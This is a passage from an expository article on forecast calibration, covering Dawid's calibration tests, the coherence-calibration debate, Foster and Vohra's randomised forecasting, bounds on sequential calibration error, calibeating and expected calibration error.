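|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| After histogram binning | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
| After smoothed isotonic regression | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

Histogram binning almost eliminated the calibration error but merged forecasts that had distinguished one image from another. Smoothed isotonic regression corrected less of the error but kept those distinctions, and it had the best overall score of the three.

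### Dawid's four tests

A Brier score of 0.25 could result from poor forecasting or from unpredictable weather. If rain fell like the tosses of a fair coin, nobody could expect a better score, but if wet and dry days alternated, anyone could do better. To tell the two cases apart, we need to look for patterns that the forecaster missed.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid strengthens calibration in four steps. Each test compares the average forecast with the observed frequency, and the steps differ only in which days the tester may choose. All the tests use admissible selections, so coherent forecasters who learn the outcomes are certain that they will pass, and failing discredits their forecasts.

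*Overall calibration* uses all the days and is the same as mean calibration. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day fails this test in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days. If it rains every other day, that forecaster passes, and so does one who predicts every day's weather perfectly.

*Probability calibration*, or full calibration, takes each forecast level in turn and uses the days with forecasts at or very near it. The forecaster of the 400 days and the one who says 75 and 25 percent fail this test, but the constant forecaster still passes.

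*Subset calibration* checks calibration on any set of days that the tester picks without considering the outcomes or the forecaster's information, such as every second day. In alternating weather, the constant forecaster fails this test because its forecasts average 0.5 on odd days, when it always rains. The perfect forecaster passes, with an average of 1 on those days.

Checking forecasts on a list of dates chosen in advance cannot detect a pattern that doesn't follow the calendar. In the town where rain tends to follow rain, about 30 percent of the days on any long list of this kind will be rainy, so the forecaster who always says 0.3 passes.

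*Information-based calibration* lets the tester choose which days to test using any information the forecaster had before each outcome, but only that information. Dawid's example is a test on only the Tuesdays that follow two rainy days. As in the previous section, the forecaster in the town who always says 0.3 fails a test on the days after a rainy day.

| Weather | Forecasts | Overall | Probability | Subset | Information-based |
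|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | always 0.5 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Alternating | 1 and 0, always right | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Alternating | 0.75 and 0.25 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Rain tends to follow rain | always 0.3 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Independent days, half of them rainy | 0.2 after rain, 0.8 after a dry day | pass | fail | pass | fail |

The last row shows that a forecaster can pass subset calibration and still fail probability calibration, although Dawid presents the tests as increasingly strong. The forecaster in that row believes in a pattern that doesn't exist. On any list of dates fixed in advance, the forecasts average 0.5 and it rains half the time, so the errors appear only when we group the days by forecast. Information-based calibration includes the other three tests. The forecaster works out the forecasts from the available information,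 so a tester with the same information can also select days by forecast.

The tests also apply to cases other than days, and to cases without feedback. Dawid considers people about whom we have separate information, such as released offenders whom a risk assessment guide has sorted into nine categories. If the forecaster knows only the category, everyone in a category must get the same forecast. The forecasts then pass every information-based test if and only if each one equals the reoffending rate in its category.

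### Why two forecasters who pass must agree

In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) proved that if two sequences of forecasts use the same information and both pass this last test, the difference between them tends to zero.

Suppose Anna and Ben have the same information and pass every test, but their forecasts differ by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days. Then one of them, say Anna, must be higher by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days. A tester can select those days, because both forecasts are known the evening before. In the long run, the frequency of rain on the selected days has to match Anna's average forecast and also Ben's, which is at least 0.1 lower. It can't match both, so at least one of them fails a test. The same argument works for any positive difference, however small, so Anna's and Ben's forecasts can differ by more than that on only finitely many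 days.

Dawid used computability theory to make "every test" precise. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) restates the definition. Forecasts are *computably calibrated* for a sequence of outcomes if they pass the calibration test on the days picked by each computable selection rule. A selection rule is computable if a computer program could apply it to each day using the earlier outcomes and that day's forecast.

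This restriction is necessary because requiring a list to be "fixed in advance" does not rule out any list by itself. Among all possible lists of tosses of a fair coin, one contains exactly the tosses that land heads. If we allowed that list as a test, a forecaster who gave heads a probability of 0.5 every time would fail. There are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, and each has zero probability of selecting a subsequence of fair tosses with the wrong long-run frequency, so the forecaster passes all of their tests together with probability one.

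The forecasts must be computable too. If programs produce Anna's and Ben's forecasts, another program can run both and pick out the days on which they differ, so the test that separates them is one of the permitted tests. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* illustrates this requirement with an example in which God chose the rainy days at random before the beginning of time, so the probability of rain on each day has always been either 0 or 1. Forecasts that matched these choices would be perfect, but with probability one no program could produce them. Computable forecasts that pass every test must converge to 0.5.

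### Forecasts that pass may not exist

Dawid's theorem compares forecasts that pass his tests, but does not guarantee that any forecasts do. For any forecasting program, it could rain on exactly the days when the program's forecast is below 0.5. The program would then be badly miscalibrated on those days, on the remaining days, or on both.

This weather defeats one program, but another might predict it perfectly. Mark Schervish proved in 1985 that a single sequence can defeat every program. One way to construct such a sequence is to take the programs in turn, returning to each infinitely often, and make each turn long enough to spoil that program's whole record so far. No computable forecasts pass on such a sequence, so there are none for the theorem to compare. Even when some do pass, Dawid's proof gives no method for finding them.

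The theorem also concerns only the limit. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, points out that this kind of result gives no explicit inequalities for a finite record. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, describes a later version that does. A sceptic starts with one unit of play money against Anna and another against Ben, and bets against each of them at their own odds without ever going into debt. The bets against Anna favour whatever Ben considers more likely than she does, and vice versa. If pᵢ and qᵢ are their forecasts for day i, the sceptic can ensure that after n days

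(money won from Anna) × (money won from Ben) ≥ exp[(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²],

where "money won" includes the starting unit. If the forecasts differ by 0.1 every day for 1,000 days, the sum is 10 and the product is at least 22,000. At least one of the two amounts must therefore exceed 148. If a forecaster's probabilities were right, the sceptic would have at most a 1 in 148 chance of ever turning one unit into 148, so this is strong evidence against that forecaster.

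### What this implies about one person's risk

Dawid's theorem seems to offer a way to define the "true" risk that a particular person will reoffend or fall ill, without requiring many identical people. It also gives forecasts that pass the calibration tests a kind of objectivity, because any two forecasters who pass using the same information must eventually agree.

But the agreement holds only in the long run. If we change one person's forecast from 0.1 to 0.9, or even change a thousand forecasts, the long-run averages stay the same, so the altered forecasts still pass. As Dawid points out, the theorem therefore does not determine any single person's risk.

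Which forecasts pass also depends on what the forecaster knows. In the town where rain tends to follow rain, someone who never learns whether it rained can do no better than 0.3 every day, and passes every test that uses only what they know. Someone who knows yesterday's weather must say 0.65 after a rainy day and 0.15 after a dry one to pass. It rains on 30 percent of days, so the better-informed forecasts average 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.3. Dawid shows that this holds in general. Among cases to which the less informed forecaster gives a probability of 0.4, the better-informed forecasts vary but average 0.4 in the limit. With enough information, all the forecasts might be 0 or 1, but 0.3 would still be the right probability for people who lack that information.

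The order of the cases is another problem. Days have a natural order, but when many students each take several examinations more than once, their attempts can be arranged in a single sequence in different ways. Dawid notes that these different orders could lead to incompatible requirements.

Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. For a prisoner being considered for parole, he would form his own probability from everything he knows and invite others to judge it by his record on many other cases. If his forecasts have passed a suitable set of tests, he thinks we might expect them to be close to those of other forecasters who have passed with the same information. More detailed information makes this harder. He therefore suggests that a court might reasonably prefer forecasts based on a few characteristics, which the law could even specify.

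### Strong calibration and multicalibration

Strong calibration, the highest of the grades used in medicine, is much like information-based calibration, but it applies to a population instead of a sequence, with the model's predictors as the forecaster's information. A model is strongly calibrated exactly when its average forecast equals the observed frequency in every group that its predictors can define. Two strongly calibrated models with the same predictors must give the same forecast for every combination of predictors, except those with zero probability. But strong calibration can rarely be checked.

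*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires less. Someone first chooses a collection of groups, such as women, people over 65 and people with diabetes. The groups may overlap. As Gopalan and Hu explain, the forecasts must then be calibrated within every group in the collection. For each group S and each forecast v that occurs in it,

E[Y | p = v, S] = v.

This is full calibration if the collection contains only the whole population, and strong calibration if it contains every possible group, down to single combinations of predictors. The useful collections lie between these extremes. With ten predictors that each take three equally common values, there are 59,049 combinations but only 30 groups of the form "this predictor has this value", each containing a third of the patients. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* reports that the amount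 of data needed for multicalibration grows only modestly with the number of groups. It also notes that Dawid speculated in 1985 about restricting his tests in a similar way for finite data.

Gopalan and Hu motivate multicalibration with a model that is calibrated for patients in general but not for those with a particular medical history. Suppose 1,000 patients have a forecast of 0.2 and 200 of them develop the disease, so the forecast is correct for the group as a whole. If 100 of them have the history and 40 of these develop the disease, the frequency is 40 percent among those patients and about 18 percent among the other 900. The model is not multicalibrated if the collection of groups includes patients with the history.

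Whether this matters depends on the decision. A doctor who treats anyone with a forecast risk of at least 15 percent treats all 1,000 patients, and would do the same if the groups had separate forecasts. A doctor who requires a forecast risk of at least 30 percent treats none of them, although 100 have an actual risk of 40 percent.

Full calibration lets people who act on a forecast estimate their average loss correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss is as small as possible. *Three Types of Calibration using Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2026) gives precise loss estimation as one of two reasons for wanting calibrated forecasts. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day brings a loss of 0.1 and being without one in the rain brings a loss of 0.9, so carrying one minimizes the expected loss whenever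 the probability of rain is at least 0.1. If it rains only on odd days, someone who relies on the constant forecaster carries an umbrella every day and correctly expects an average loss of 0.05, while someone who carries one only on odd days loses nothing.

Multicalibration rules this out for the groups in the collection. When the forecast is v, the frequency is v inside the group and therefore also outside it. The best action depends only on this frequency and the person's losses, so nobody can do better by also taking the group into account. A 2022 theorem develops this idea into *omniprediction*, in which a single set of forecasts does as well as every rule in some class, for each of a large family of loss functions. The forecasters do not need to know in advance who will use the forecasts or what losses those users will have.

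Unlike Dawid's strongest test, multicalibration does not force two models to agree. Dawid's tests include the comparison between the two forecasters, but multicalibration uses groups chosen in advance, which may not include the patients on whom the models differ. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* turns those patients into a new group. If two models differ by more than 0.2 on 20 percent of patients, then one model gives the higher forecast for at least half of them, or 10 percent of all patients. On that group the average forecasts differ by more than 0.2, so at least one model's average is more than 0.1 away from the observed frequency. Shifting that model's forecasts for the group so that their average matches the observed frequency reduces its Brier score by at least 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001. The score cannot fall below zero, so after a limited number of such corrections the two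 models must agree to within 0.2 on most patients.

Two reconciled models may still disagree about a few people. In the paper's example, a man named Kasey is among the 1 percent for whom the forecasts differ, and the data cannot settle his risk. The paper suggests that such cases are rare enough for an institution to refer them to a panel of experts, or to use whichever forecast is more favourable to the person.

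## Whether coherence and calibration conflict, and whether calibration can be guaranteed

Dawid considered his theorem bad news for the theory of coherence. His argument has three premises:

1. Coherent forecasters who learn the outcomes give probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run.
2. Miscalibration is common, as far as finite records can show, and no realistic forecaster feels completely safe from it.
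3. Nobody should give probability zero to something that may well happen.

Coherence is supposed to be a minimum requirement of rationality, but the first two premises imply that every coherent forecaster violates the third.

### Cromwell's rule

The third premise is a version of *Cromwell's rule*. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. A probability of zero is dangerous because evidence can't change it. If a person gives an event probability zero, they must also give probability zero to that event occurring together with any other. The event therefore still has probability zero after they learn anything to which they had given positive probability.

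Coherence alone allows such zeros, because it rules out only bets that are certain to lose. Someone who gives an event probability zero will accept a bet that loses if the event happens and pays nothing otherwise. This bet can never win, but it isn't certain to lose. In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny proposed a stricter principle that also forbids these bets, and therefore requires a positive probability for every possible event. This principle doesn't work for continuous quantities, such as where a dart lands on a board, because there are too many exact points for each to have a positive probability.

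Dawid therefore exempts events that people can safely ignore, such as the dart hitting one exact point named in advance. He finds the rule compelling for all other events, and thinks miscalibration is usually one of them. But under the theorem, coherent forecasters must treat miscalibration as safe to ignore, and he wrote that this shook his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence.

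### Why forecasters can't coherently recalibrate themselves

If rain has followed only 20 percent of a forecaster's 0.3 forecasts, other people can correct for this by treating the next 0.3 as 0.2. Dawid asks whether the forecaster can make the same correction and announce 0.2 instead.

A forecaster who settles on a 0.3 probability of rain after seeing the past record can't coherently use the same record to change it to 0.2. The argument for the change seems good. If the forecaster regards all the days that at first suggested 0.3 as exchangeable, and it rained on 20 percent of a long run of them, then 0.2 is the right probability for the next one. But the 0.3 was already the probability of rain given everything known that evening, including the record, so the forecaster would have two probabilities for the same event based on the same information. Having two is harmless if they depend on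 different information, as they do for someone who answers a list of questions and sees the results afterwards.

Bets show what goes wrong. Suppose the forecaster's joint distribution Π implies a 0.3 probability of rain on 2 June, given a particular record and particular weather up to 1 June. In January, the forecaster should therefore consider it fair to agree to pay 0.30 on 1 June for a ticket worth 1 if it rains the next day, with the deal called off if the record or the weather turns out differently. If everything turns out as described and the forecaster then recalibrates to 0.2, it will seem fair to sell the ticket for 0.20. This loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. (A small extra bet on the record itself would produce a loss in every case.)

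A forecaster with a different Π might have said 0.2 on 1 June from the start. The theorem applies to that forecaster too, so they must be just as certain of being well calibrated.

Dawid's solution is to treat Π as doctors would treat a computer system for diagnosis. Its makers tune it on past patients, and doctors use it while it seems to work. If its predictions clash with the results, the makers modify or replace it. Nobody considered the system infallible, so there is no paradox. Dawid thinks forecasters should hold their own beliefs just as tentatively, and notes that the statistician George Box had recently described scientific models similarly. He admits that revising Π this way is incoherent, and that the revised forecasts are not guaranteed to be better calibrated than coherent ones.

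### Three replies

Kadane's point that no finite record constrains a limit is a reply to the paradox, because it means forecasters never observe the event to which they gave probability zero. He added that anyone with a complete Π has already decided how to respond to every possible record, and asked why such a person should change anything when a terrible one occurs. He did not find the forecaster's certainty unreasonable. It expresses a belief that in the infinitely distant future the forecaster will have learned everything about the next day's rain except an irreducible random part.

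The first point removes the strict contradiction with Cromwell's rule, but coherence still requires forecasters to be more sure of their own forecasts than any sensible person is. The Π-probability that the average forecast and the frequency of rain differ by 0.1 or more after 10,000 days isn't zero, but a standard inequality for martingales shows that it is less than one in 10⁸⁶.

The second point depends on having a complete joint distribution Π, and Kadane himself argued that nobody can have one. Real forecasters have only fragments of it, so when a bad record surprises them, they may be filling in a part they had never thought about. Their revision is then reasonable, but the theorem doesn't describe any actual person. In practice this is close to Dawid's position. Forecasters also don't always learn everything in the end. For example, one who uses (r + 1)/(n + 2) never learns that rain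 tends to follow rain.

Lad (1984), in *The calibration question*, rejects the criterion, arguing that a limiting frequency is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event. He proposes an operational definition of calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and shows that every coherent body of opinion is calibrated in this sense. A believer in subjective probability may attribute bad results to luck, but must weigh this against the possibility that their knowledge was inadequate.

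Lad's definition avoids the paradox by changing the meaning of "well calibrated". Kadane's person who is sure of rain on exactly the odd-numbered days is coherent, so they would count as well calibrated under this definition, but nobody could safely rely on their forecasts. The appeal to luck is also limited, because a forecaster can blame luck for a few bad weeks but hardly for an event with a probability of one in 10⁸⁶.

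The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld concluded in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration is useless in the long run and harmful in the short run. Every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is equally sure of being calibrated in the long run, so before any outcomes arrive, calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. Once outcomes arrive, the forecasters' records can differ greatly.

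In the short run, judging forecasters by calibration encourages them to hedge. Suppose a forecaster has given rain a probability of 0.7 on 10 days, and it rained on 6 of them, one fewer than expected. The forecaster now believes that rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.9, a number they have never used before. They want a low score, where the score is the gap between the number of rainy days and the sum of the forecasts at each forecast level, added up over all levels.

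| Announcement | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 0.7 (hedged) | 7.7 − 7 = 0.7 | 7.7 − 6 = 1.7 | 0.80 |

Because rain is likely tomorrow, saying 0.7 would probably bring the forecaster's old record closer to calibration. The Brier score does not reward this hedging, because the expected squared error is 0.09 for the honest forecast and 0.13 for the hedged one. Seidenfeld's second objection is a good reason not to pay forecasters according to their calibration, although it does not make coherent forecasters any less certain of being calibrated.

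### Whether a forecaster can be safe from every sequence

At the end of his 1982 paper, Dawid considered whether the conflict could be resolved by a Π that was calibrated whatever happened. Its forecasts would be calibrated because they took account of their own past calibration, and they would still be coherent and match the bets the forecaster would accept. He doubted that such a "self-calibrating" distribution could exist but did not rule it out.

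Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question in a note of less than a page. Whenever the forecaster says x, nature makes it rain with a different probability f(x), where

f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is greater than 1/2.

It rains with probability 0.8 after a forecast of 0.3, with probability 1 after 0.5, and with probability 0.2 after 0.8. The probability of rain after a forecast of x, f(x), never equals x. If a forecast x recurs infinitely often, the outcomes on those days behave like independent trials with probability f(x) of rain, so the frequency of rain converges to f(x) instead of x. The forecaster's distribution Π assigns probability zero to this kind of failure, even though it occurs.

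A forecaster can still pass the test with Dawid's shrinking windows against Oakes's function if the forecasts fall towards 0.5 without ever reaching it (0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on), because f(x) then rises towards 0.5. The simpler adversary from the previous section prevents this. It makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, so this forecaster would never see rain. Every forecast below 0.5 is too low by more than 0.5, and every other forecast is too high by at least 0.5. Errors at the same forecast level all have the same sign, so they can't cancel, and the average gap between forecast and frequency is always at least 0.5.

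This argument does not depend on the forecaster being coherent. It applies to any rule that gives a definite forecast for each history, including a rule that says when to discard one model and adopt another, so Dawid's tentative forecaster is no safer than the coherent one. The weather does not have to react to the forecasts, because the rule determines the sequence that defeats it.

Belot proved in 2013 that failure is typical in a topological sense. After any finite record, the weather can follow the adversary's rule until the forecasts are wrong by more than 0.4 on average, either on the days with forecasts below 0.5 or on the other days. This happens again and again in all sequences outside a *meagre*, or topologically small, set. A coherent forecaster is therefore certain that the weather will belong to that meagre set. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, published the same year, Belot argued that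 such theorems make a sort of arrogance compulsory for Bayesians.

One answer is that a meagre set can have a high probability. The sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads converges also form a meagre set, so anyone who used topological size as a guide to belief would have to expect that the share of heads from a fair coin will never converge. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, and it seems decisive against the topological version of the charge.

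Adam Elga gave a different answer in *Bayesian Humility* (2016). The convergence theorems assume *countable additivity*: the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti did not accept this as a requirement of coherence, and without it a coherent person may doubt that their opinions will converge. Dawid wrote in 1982 that he believed dropping the assumption would not change his general conclusion. The finite version of the paradox supports him, since the bound of one in 10⁸⁶ after 10,000 days needs only finite additivity. Neither answer addresses his second premise, which is about forecasters' actual records, not the number of ways they could fail.

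### Foster and Vohra's way out

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, describe forecasting as a game against nature. Oakes's argument shows that a forecaster who may not randomise loses. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who may randomise can win, meaning that the forecasts and the frequencies come arbitrarily close to each other whatever the weather. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, the editors of several journals rejected the paper without review because they thought the result could not be true. The paper was published seven years after it appeared as a technical report.

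The adversary needs to know whether today's forecast is below 0.5. If the forecaster picks today's number at random, an adversary who knows the method and every earlier forecast still doesn't know that number. Suppose it has rained on five more days than expected after forecasts of 0.4, and on five fewer days than expected after forecasts of 0.5. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between the two numbers. The next table shows how the total error at these two levels changes.

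| Weather | If the coin picks 0.4 | If the coin picks 0.5 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.05 |
| Dry | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.05 |

The error grows by 0.05 a day on average, and the adversary can't increase this. With forecasts in steps of 0.01, it would grow by only 0.005. A suitable pair of neighbouring levels always exists, unless some level has no error. It can't rain less often than announced after a forecast of 0, or more often than announced after a forecast of 1, so the errors must change sign somewhere in between. A full proof must also deal with unequal errors and with random fluctuations around zero. Foster and Hart call this approach *forecast hedging*, and it deliberately uses the behaviour that Seidenfeld complained about.

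Hart had found a shorter proof in 1995, which shows that success is possible but doesn't give a method for achieving it. The proof starts with an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows nature's strategy and so knows the probability of rain each day given everything that has happened. The strategy can set these probabilities in any way.

1. The forecaster rounds each day's probability to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Each forecast is then off by at most 1/(2N).
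2. The outcomes also vary randomly around the probabilities. As in the proof of Dawid's theorem, these errors are uncorrelated from day to day. After T days they add at most ½√(N/T) to the expected average gap between forecast and frequency.
3. If T is at least N³, this second part is also at most 1/(2N), so the expected gap is at most 1/N.

The remaining step uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Suppose that, in a game with finitely many strategies, a player can keep the expected loss at or below some value whenever the opponent's strategy is revealed beforehand. Then the player has a single randomised strategy that keeps it at or below that value against every opposing strategy, without knowing which one the opponent will use. In matching pennies, for example, a player who knows how likely the opponent is to show heads can win at least half the time on average, and tossing a coin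 gives the same guarantee without this knowledge. Rounding the forecasts and fixing the number of days makes the forecasting game finite, so the forecaster has a randomised strategy that keeps the expected gap at or below 1/N whatever the weather.

With ten forecast values, 1,000 days are enough for an expected gap of at most 0.1, and a more careful version of Hart's calculation reduces this to 760. For a gap of 0.01, the simple calculation gives a million days, or more than 2,700 years.

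Calibration is guaranteed only with high probability. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, state that for any small number ε, the probability that the calibration score is below ε is greater than 1 − ε in the limit. This probability comes entirely from the forecaster's own random choices, so the result holds for every sequence of outcomes and needs no assumption about the weather. An unlucky series of random choices can still spoil a finite record. The guarantee also requires today's outcome to be settled without knowledge of today's forecast. If people hear the forecast and their reaction determines the outcome, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one, the adversary can again respond to the forecast itself, and randomising doesn't help.

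The result also doesn't reconcile calibration with coherence. A coherent forecaster has one probability for rain tomorrow. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.5 announces a number that doesn't express a degree of belief, and wouldn't necessarily bet at those odds. Dawid had asked for forecasts that were always calibrated and also represented the forecaster's betting behaviour, but Foster and Vohra's method provides only calibration.

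### How fast the error can shrink

Mathematicians measure the speed by the total error after T days. For each forecast level, they take the absolute difference between the number of rainy days and the sum of the forecasts, then add up these differences. Dividing this total by T gives the average gap between forecast and frequency.

Foster and Vohra's method keeps the expected total calibration error to at most the order of T^(2/3). If a fair coin decides the weather, every forecaster incurs an error of at least order √T, because the number of heads typically misses its expected value by that order. Qiao and Valiant's *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020) gave the first way of choosing outcomes that forces a larger error than the coin does. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) improved both the upper and lower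 bounds, but did not state how far the upper bound's exponent falls below 2/3. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* gave the first explicit number.

| Result | Order of total error | For a million days, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra: a forecaster can achieve | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson: a forecaster can achieve | T^0.662942288 | 9,500 |
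| Dagan and colleagues: an adversary can force | T^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Qiao and Valiant: an adversary can force | T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Fair coin | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

The best possible exponent is therefore between about 0.544 and 0.663. The average gap per day must shrink more slowly than one over the square root of the number of days, the rate a coherent forecaster expects under Π.

The recent progress comes from a board game that Qiao and Valiant invented and Dagan and colleagues modified. One player points to an empty cell in a row, and the other puts a plus or a minus in it. The second player may also remove any minus to the left of that cell and any plus to its right. The first player wants as many signs as possible left at the end, and the second wants as few as possible. Each cell represents a forecast level, and a plus means that it has rained too often on days when that level was forecast.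 If the chance of rain is now lower than that level, the forecaster can announce the level again to reduce the surplus of rainy days, which corresponds to removing a plus on the right. Dagan and colleagues proved that good strategies for the second player give good forecasting methods, and that good strategies for the first player give strong adversaries.

Their forecasting method relies on the minimax theorem, which doesn't provide an efficient way to compute the forecasts. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, found an efficient method that also has an error bound that improves on T^(2/3), again without an explicit exponent.

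The adversary that makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5 can do little harm when error is measured by *calibration distance*, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 0.499 and 0.501 against this adversary. At each of these two levels, the forecast differs from the frequency of rain by about 0.5. But it rains every second day, so changing every forecast to 0.5 would make them perfectly calibrated, and this takes a change of only 0.001 a day.

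For this reason, a forecaster doesn't need to randomise to keep the calibration distance small. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, report that a non-random method from 2025 keeps it to at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T days, or 2,001 over a million days. In November 2026 they also proved that no forecaster, randomised or not, can do better than order √T. Their proof used ideas partly developed by the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra.

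A fair coin is not enough to prove this, because a forecaster who knows that the outcomes are coin tosses can cancel past errors with slightly biased forecasts, at almost no penalty. Ji and Gu's adversary makes the penalty larger. If it has rained more often than forecast so far, the adversary makes rain more likely than usual, so the forecaster has to forecast even further above 0.5 to reduce the surplus. A test that weights each error depending on the forecast's distance from 0.5 detects this. If the surplus reaches √T/3, the adversary makes it rain every day after that, so the surplus can never shrink. It treats a deficit the same way, with dry days.

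### What a calibrated record proves about knowledge

Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can use Foster and Vohra's method, so a good calibration record does not prove that a forecaster understands the weather, even if the weather has no stable frequencies.

Testing more subsets of days doesn't prevent a randomised method from passing. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra about rules that select days by the past outcomes and by the interval in which the forecast falls. For any list of such rules that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even one that includes every rule a computer could apply, a randomised method passes all the tests on every sequence of outcomes. This doesn't conflict with Dawid's proof that forecasters who pass every computable test must agree, because his proof concerns forecasts that a program computes from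 the past without random choices.

Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result, which also covers tests unrelated to calibration. Suppose a test is decided after a fixed number of days, and anyone who announces the true probabilities has at least a 95 percent chance of passing it, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows only how the test works can also have at least a 95 percent chance of passing it on every sequence of outcomes.

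The proof uses another game, this time between the forecaster and nature. If nature announced its strategy, even a random mixture of several weather patterns, the forecaster could calculate the true probability of rain each day and would pass, because the test passes anyone who forecasts the true probabilities. A version of the minimax theorem then gives the forecaster a randomised strategy that passes without the announcement. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because a secret test is equivalent to a random choice among known tests, and if each of these passes true forecasts, so does the random choice.

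Sandroni's theorem applies only to tests that pass the true probabilities whatever process generates the weather. It doesn't cover a tester who assumes something about that process, such as that the climate changes little from year to year. The theorem also concerns a single forecaster judged alone. Foster and Vohra quote Mark Schervish's observation that it is harder for nature to make many forecasters look bad at once than to make one look bad.

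Unlike calibration, *merging* requires knowledge. A calibrated forecaster's forecasts will eventually agree with past outcomes, while a forecaster with merging opinions can eventually rely on the forecasts for the future. To guarantee merging, the forecasts would have to pass the tests for all possible selection rules, of which there are uncountably many.

What we can infer from a good record therefore depends on what we know about how the forecasts were made. Good calibration is some evidence of sound reasoning if the forecaster worked from air pressure and satellite images without ever checking past calibration. But if the forecaster might have used a hedging method, it shows only that people can take the announced probabilities at face value, on average.

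### Calibeating

Foster and Hart conclude that people should identify experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone, because hedging can guarantee calibration on every sequence but cannot guarantee good sorting. A forecaster who hedges to become calibrated may discard knowledge, so Foster and Hart ask whether one can become calibrated without losing expertise.

In hindsight, replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on all the days that received it removes the calibration term from the Brier score and leaves the sorting of days unchanged. Foster and Hart call reducing the score by this amount *calibeating*, and show how to do it day by day, without hindsight. Each evening, a second forecaster sees the original forecast and announces the frequency of rain on earlier days with that same forecast.

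The forecaster from the previous section says 75 and 25 percent in alternating weather. The first time each number appears, there is no earlier frequency to use. After that, the substitute forecast is 100 percent whenever the original is 75 percent, and 0 percent whenever the original is 25 percent. The substitute's Brier score tends to zero, while the original's stays at 0.0625.

The method works for any weather and any original forecasts from a finite list, even if the frequencies never stabilize, but it needs enough data to estimate them. The forecaster of the 400 days has a calibration term of 0.01. If the days are independent, with the chances of rain in the table, errors in the early estimates would worsen the substitute's score by about 0.011 a day, slightly more than it gains. With 10,000 days at each level, this loss falls to about 0.0002 a day, so the substitute keeps nearly all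 of the 0.01 gain.

This partly answers Dawid's worry that an incoherent revision might not improve anything. The substitute corrects each forecast by its own record, which Dawid showed a coherent forecaster can't do, and in the long run its Brier score is at least as good as the original's. The correction removes the calibration term if the original forecasts were miscalibrated, and makes the score almost no worse if they were already calibrated. But the guarantee applies to the Brier score, not to calibration. The substitute gives a definite number for each history, so by Oakes's argument it may itself be miscalibrated, and then somebody else could calibeat it. Foster and Hart also give a randomised method that calibeats the original and is itself calibrated, and methods that calibeat several forecasters at once.

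In *Proper Calibeating* (2025, revised June 2026), Foster and Hart investigate whether these results depend on the Brier score. They consider all scoring rules that have bounded penalties and are *proper*, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by announcing what they believe. Under any such rule, the calibration term is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier score's calibration term. So if the Brier score's calibration term tends to zero, the calibration terms of all these rules do too.

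A forecaster who calibeats another under one proper scoring rule may not do so under a different one. In one counterexample, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and one calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under the spherical score, another standard rule. Different rules can rank the same two ways of sorting the days differently. To calibeat under every bounded proper rule, a forecaster has to keep a separate record for each combination of the original forecast and the replacement. The simple substitution method still works for proper rules whose penalties don't change too abruptly with the forecast.

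## How expected calibration error differs from Dawid's requirement

Machine-learning researchers usually summarize calibration in one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). For a yes-or-no event, it is the average absolute gap between forecast probability and observed frequency:

ECE = E|E[Y | p] − p|.

The inner average is the frequency of the event among the cases with forecast p. The outer average runs over all cases, so common forecasts count more than rare ones. In the 400-day record, the gap between forecast and frequency is 0.1 at each of the four levels, so the ECE is 0.10. The calibration term of the Brier score averages the squares of the same gaps, and its square root is never smaller than the ECE.

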